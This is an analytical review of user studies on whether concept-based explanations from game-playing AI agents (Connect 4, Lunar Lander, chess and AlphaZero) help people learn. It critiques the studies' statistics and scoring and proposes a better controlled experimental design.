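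### Learning Connect 4 from an expert's reasons

Das and colleagues measured whether people played better after reading the explanations from State2Explanation, which retrieves a fixed sentence about the concepts in a move. They recruited novices online. Each participant played two practice games and three scored games, watched an expert play three games, and then played three more scored games without help. The expert was a trained agent, but participants weren't told this, in case their opinions of AI affected the results.

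The study had 75 participants, 15 in each of five groups. The groups differed only in what they read about the expert's moves. The table shows how much the score, explained below, changed between the two sets of scored games.

| What participants read | Mean change in score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.039 | 0.222 |
| The move | −0.041 | 0.114 |
| The move and the values of all possible moves | −0.104 | 0.346 |
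| The move and its concepts, from the researchers' rules | +0.256 | 0.318 |
| The move and its concepts, from State2Explanation | +0.215 | 0.194 |

The groups differed significantly overall ($F(4,70) = 8.56$, $p < 0.001$). The State2Explanation group improved more than the groups that read nothing ($t = 3.08$, $p < 0.05$), only the move ($t = 3.25$, $p < 0.05$) or the action values ($t = 4.03$, $p < 0.01$). Every group watched the same kind of expert play and two comparison groups also read the recommended moves, so neither watching nor knowing the move can explain the difference.

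The concept groups clearly did better on average, but two of the three reported comparisons may be borderline. The published means and standard deviations give an $F$ of only about 6.4, and $t$ values of about 2.75 and 2.77 for the comparisons with the first two groups. The test that Das and colleagues used requires a $t$ of about 2.80 for significance with five groups of this size.

State2Explanation's retrieval errors did no obvious harm, since its group improved almost as much as the group whose concepts came straight from the rules. But with 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss.

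### Does the Connect 4 score favour concepts?

The score is the total reward a participant earned in a game, divided by the number of moves they made:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R(s_n, a_n)$$

The rewards are the agent's training bonuses (10 for a win, 5 for a block, 1 for a three-in-a-row or the centre), and the explanations name the same concepts. Someone who reads that a move provides centre dominance learns a way to earn points, whether or not it wins the game. The other groups had to work out what was worth doing from the expert's moves.

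The average gain of 0.215 points per move comes to about 2.6 points over a 12-move game. A participant could gain that much by winning one more game in every four, or by making two or three more moves in the centre per game without winning more often. Das and colleagues don't report how many games participants won in the main text or appendices, so it isn't clear which happened. Participants always moved first, which guarantees a win with perfect play, but novices may still have won few games against a well-trained agent.

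The score can rank a loss above a draw. A participant who loses after eight moves, with two moves in the centre and two three-in-a-rows, scores $4/8 = 0.5$. A participant who fills the board and draws after 21 moves, with two moves in the centre and one block, scores $7/21 \approx 0.33$.

The result still has some value, because blocks and wins carry the largest rewards, and a novice who learns to block has learned something about Connect 4. But the study shows that people do more of what the explanations name, which is a weaker finding than that they play better. It also didn't test whether they understood the agent, because nobody asked them to predict its moves or values.

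### Filtering and grouping in Lunar Lander

For Lunar Lander, Das and colleagues split 105 participants into seven groups of 15. The procedure was similar, but participants watched the expert fly only once. Three groups read explanations that the researchers had shortened by filtering, grouping, or both.

| What participants read | Mean change in score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.051 | 0.191 |
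| The action | −0.049 | 0.136 |
| The action and the values of all actions | −0.067 | 0.211 |
| Concepts, in full | −0.043 | 0.192 |
| Concepts, filtered | +0.034 | 0.190 |
| Concepts, grouped | +0.100 | 0.154 |
| Concepts, filtered and grouped | +0.156 | 0.182 |

The groups again differed significantly ($F(6,98) = 3.67$, $p < 0.01$). Only the group whose explanations were shortened in both ways did significantly better than the groups that read nothing ($t = 3.15$), the action alone ($t = 3.35$), the action values ($t = 3.59$) or the full concept explanations ($t = 3.19$). The group that read the full explanations did no better than the group that read nothing, probably because the explanations were so repetitive.

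Filtering may add nothing once the steps are grouped. Participants given both kinds of shortening improved by only 0.056 more than those given grouping alone, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.066. These results don't quite support Das and colleagues' conclusion that both kinds are crucial.

The score is less of a problem in this study. The concepts again match the rewards, but the rewards were already part of the game. The full explanations also named every rewarded concept and didn't raise the score, so naming what earns points is evidently not enough. It is harder to rule out that the grouped explanations helped because they gave clear instructions. A grouped sentence tells the reader which engines to fire over several steps, and no group read these instructions without the reasons.

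### Explanations with no content

After both studies, Das and colleagues asked participants whether their play had improved. Participants in every group tended to agree, including those whose average score had fallen slightly. Every group that read explanations also tended to agree that the expert's reasoning had improved their understanding, even when the explanation only named the move. These ratings alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer concept-based explanations.

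Shymanski and colleagues used chess puzzles to compare useful explanations with "placebic" ones, which sound like reasons but contain no information. They cite a small earlier study of a nutrition app in which placebic explanations increased people's trust about as much as real ones.

Each participant worked through up to ten practice puzzles and then up to five test puzzles without help. All the puzzles involved forks (one piece attacking two others) or pins (a piece that can't move without exposing a more valuable one). During practice, an assistant recommended the best move to everyone. One group saw only the recommendation. The second group also read a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and the third read an "actionable" one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, so the study tests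 whether correct concept names help people, but doesn't test any system that generates them.

The score for a puzzle was

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}}$$

Each puzzle needed two correct moves, so solving it without mistakes in 30 seconds gives $1/\sqrt{60} \approx 0.129$.

| Explanation | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 |
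| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 |

For puzzles solved without mistakes, these test scores correspond to about 41 seconds with no explanation, 48 with placebic explanations and 30 with actionable ones. The actionable group did significantly better in the test than the placebic group ($p = 0.024$), but not significantly better than the group with no explanations. During practice, the placebic group had done significantly better than the group with no explanations. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the placebic explanations gave people confidence in the assistant without teaching them anything they could use later.

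The apparent benefit of concept names depends on the comparison group. People given actionable explanations did better than those given placebic ones, but not clearly better than those given none. The comparison with no explanation may understate the benefit, because all three groups had read a page introducing forks and pins before they started. The comparison with placebic explanations may overstate it if empty sentences make people perform worse.

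The researchers removed 163 of the 371 test attempts because they were unfinished, took over five minutes or included more than ten mistakes. The groups lost similar shares, but the remaining scores can't show whether concept names helped anyone finish a puzzle. The remaining 208 attempts came from only 70 people, and the analysis appears to treat the attempts as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

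The questionnaires showed no significant differences in satisfaction with the practice ($p = 0.504$), satisfaction with the assistant ($p = 0.851$) or the perceived power of the explanations ($p = 0.213$). Contrary to the researchers' expectations, placebic explanations didn't satisfy people more than no explanation. Groups of about 30 are too small to establish that the three conditions were equally satisfying, but participants didn't notice much difference between an explanation that named the tactic and one that gave no information.

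### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero's puzzles

Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn concepts that have no names. They worked with four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, and used concepts found in AlphaZero's network. Nobody described the concepts to them. The study had three phases:

1. Each grandmaster chose moves in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
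2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. They chose moves in new puzzles for the same concepts.

Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, including the repeats in phase 2. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have chosen it.

| Grandmaster | Before (phase 1) | After (phase 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
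| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. In their comments, they called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural". One player called a position "very complicated", and another idea was "hard to spot" even with the solution visible. The comments show that the players found the material interesting, but not that anyone had learned a concept.

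Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But the eight gains, three ties and two losses add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, so the standard error must be at least 0.32. The gain may still be significant, but by a much smaller margin. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

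The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The grandmasters may have improved because they had learned the concepts, or because phase 2 showed them the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play. Someone who has just seen a dozen quiet, surprising solutions will look for more of them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that grandmasters already search for unusual ideas, so they are harder to influence. That is reasonable, but nobody tested it. The human study had no equivalent of the comparison with random positions that they included when teaching the same kind of concept to weaker versions of AlphaZero.

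The scoring also measures agreement with AlphaZero, not playing strength. The two are probably correlated, since AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, but a grandmaster who chose a different but equally good move would have scored nothing. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

The paper's abstract says the study shows that such teaching is possible at the highest human level. The main text is rightly more cautious and says that the results "should only be seen as a proof of concept". The study shows that very strong players can agree with AlphaZero more often after seeing its lines, but it doesn't establish whether the concepts contributed to this.

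### Understanding an agent in a strategy game

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson et al., 2020) tests whether explanations help people understand how an agent works. In the study, 124 people watched an agent play a simple real-time strategy game. One group saw no explanations, and another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's output. A third group saw bars that split each action's value by type of reward, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars.

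Only participants given both explanations described the agent's reasoning significantly better than those given none. But they also reported a disproportionately high mental load, and in some situations they predicted the agent's next action worse than everyone else. This suggests that adding a second kind of explanation can improve people's general understanding of an agent while making it harder for them to predict a particular decision. The study is only indirect evidence about concept-based explanations, because the bars show parts of a value, not concepts.

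Values can also be split by player. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2024) explains moves in Diplomacy, a seven-player game of shifting alliances. The system simulates the next turn many times and shows the average value each player can expect after a move. If a move by Austria helps Turkey and hurts Italy, a player might conclude that it signals friendship to Turkey and hostility to Italy. Orner and colleagues report that their methods were useful to people in two user studies, one of them on Diplomacy.

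### Deciding whether to believe an answer

A chess player who sees a surprising value has to decide whether to believe it. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of decision outside games. Its 705 participants judged either whether emails were fraudulent or which of two sparrow species was in a photograph. An AI that computes its answer from six concepts, such as "striped chest", helped some of them.

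Each participant judged ten items, and the AI was right on eight. Participants received no help, the AI's answer alone, the answer with its concepts, or the answer with concepts they could change to see whether the answer changed.

| Help from the AI | Correct, emails | Correct, birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

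Both concept groups did significantly better than people without help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the answer. Without the answer-only group, the concepts would have seemed to cause an improvement that came largely from the answer.

The concepts sometimes helped people catch mistakes. When the AI misjudged an email, people who could see its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer ($p = 0.047$). The bird task showed no significant effect of this kind. Its participants could edit the concepts, and they were more likely to change wrongly detected ones (33%) than correct ones (5%).

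About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. When they are excluded, the editable group's accuracy on birds rises to 86%, significantly better than with the answer alone ($p = 0.049$). But people who choose to edit may simply be more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because excluding non-editors made no difference for emails. They suggest that concepts help most when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to check. In chess, "White is a pawn up" would be easier to check than "White's king is unsafe".

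People who edited concepts were less inclined to agree that the AI could outperform a human novice. This may be a good sign, since they had seen more of its mistakes.

Bogani and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which people played blackjack with a concept bottleneck model. Correcting the concepts seemed to help, particularly when the AI was often wrong, but each group had only 13 people and nobody played without the AI. Bogani and colleagues criticise the State2Explanation study for its small groups too, and note that it tested concepts as a way of training people, since participants had no help in the test games.

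### A study that would isolate the effect of concepts

None of these studies separates the effect of a concept from everything that comes with it. A study of chess values could do so with five groups that spend the same time on the same positions:

| Group | What participants see after choosing a move | Compared with the group above, shows the effect of |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Nothing | – |
| Move | The agent's move | The recommendation |
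| Empty text | The move and a sentence with no content | Extra text |
| True concept | The move and a concept that holds on the board but doesn't affect the agent's value | Chess vocabulary |
| Faithful concept | The move and a concept that does affect the value | Naming the agent's reason |

The last two groups need positions on which the agent has been tested. Suppose White has a pair of bishops and Black's king is exposed, but the agent's value changes only when the exposed-king concept is removed from its activations. The true-concept group would read about the bishops and the faithful-concept group about the king. The sentences should be equally long and equally plausible to players who don't know the purpose of the study.

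Afterwards, everyone would play unaided games against a fixed opponent, scored only by their results. They would also see pairs of new positions and say which one the agent values more. Only some of these positions should involve the concepts they had read about. If the concepts matter, people should improve mainly on those positions. To test whether people can spot errors, the researchers could add positions where the agent's value is known to be wrong and ask participants which values they believe.

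The groups would have to be much larger than 15. The study would need about 90 people in each group, or 450 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, with the usual 5% error rate divided among the four comparisons. The analysis should treat each person, not each puzzle, as one observation.

Recruiting 450 grandmasters is impractical, but a small study could use each player as their own control. Each grandmaster would solve puzzles on six concepts, study AlphaZero's lines for three of them, chosen at random for that player, and then solve new puzzles on all six. Familiarity with AlphaZero's style should help on all six concepts, so extra improvement on the three studied concepts would be evidence that the player had learned them.
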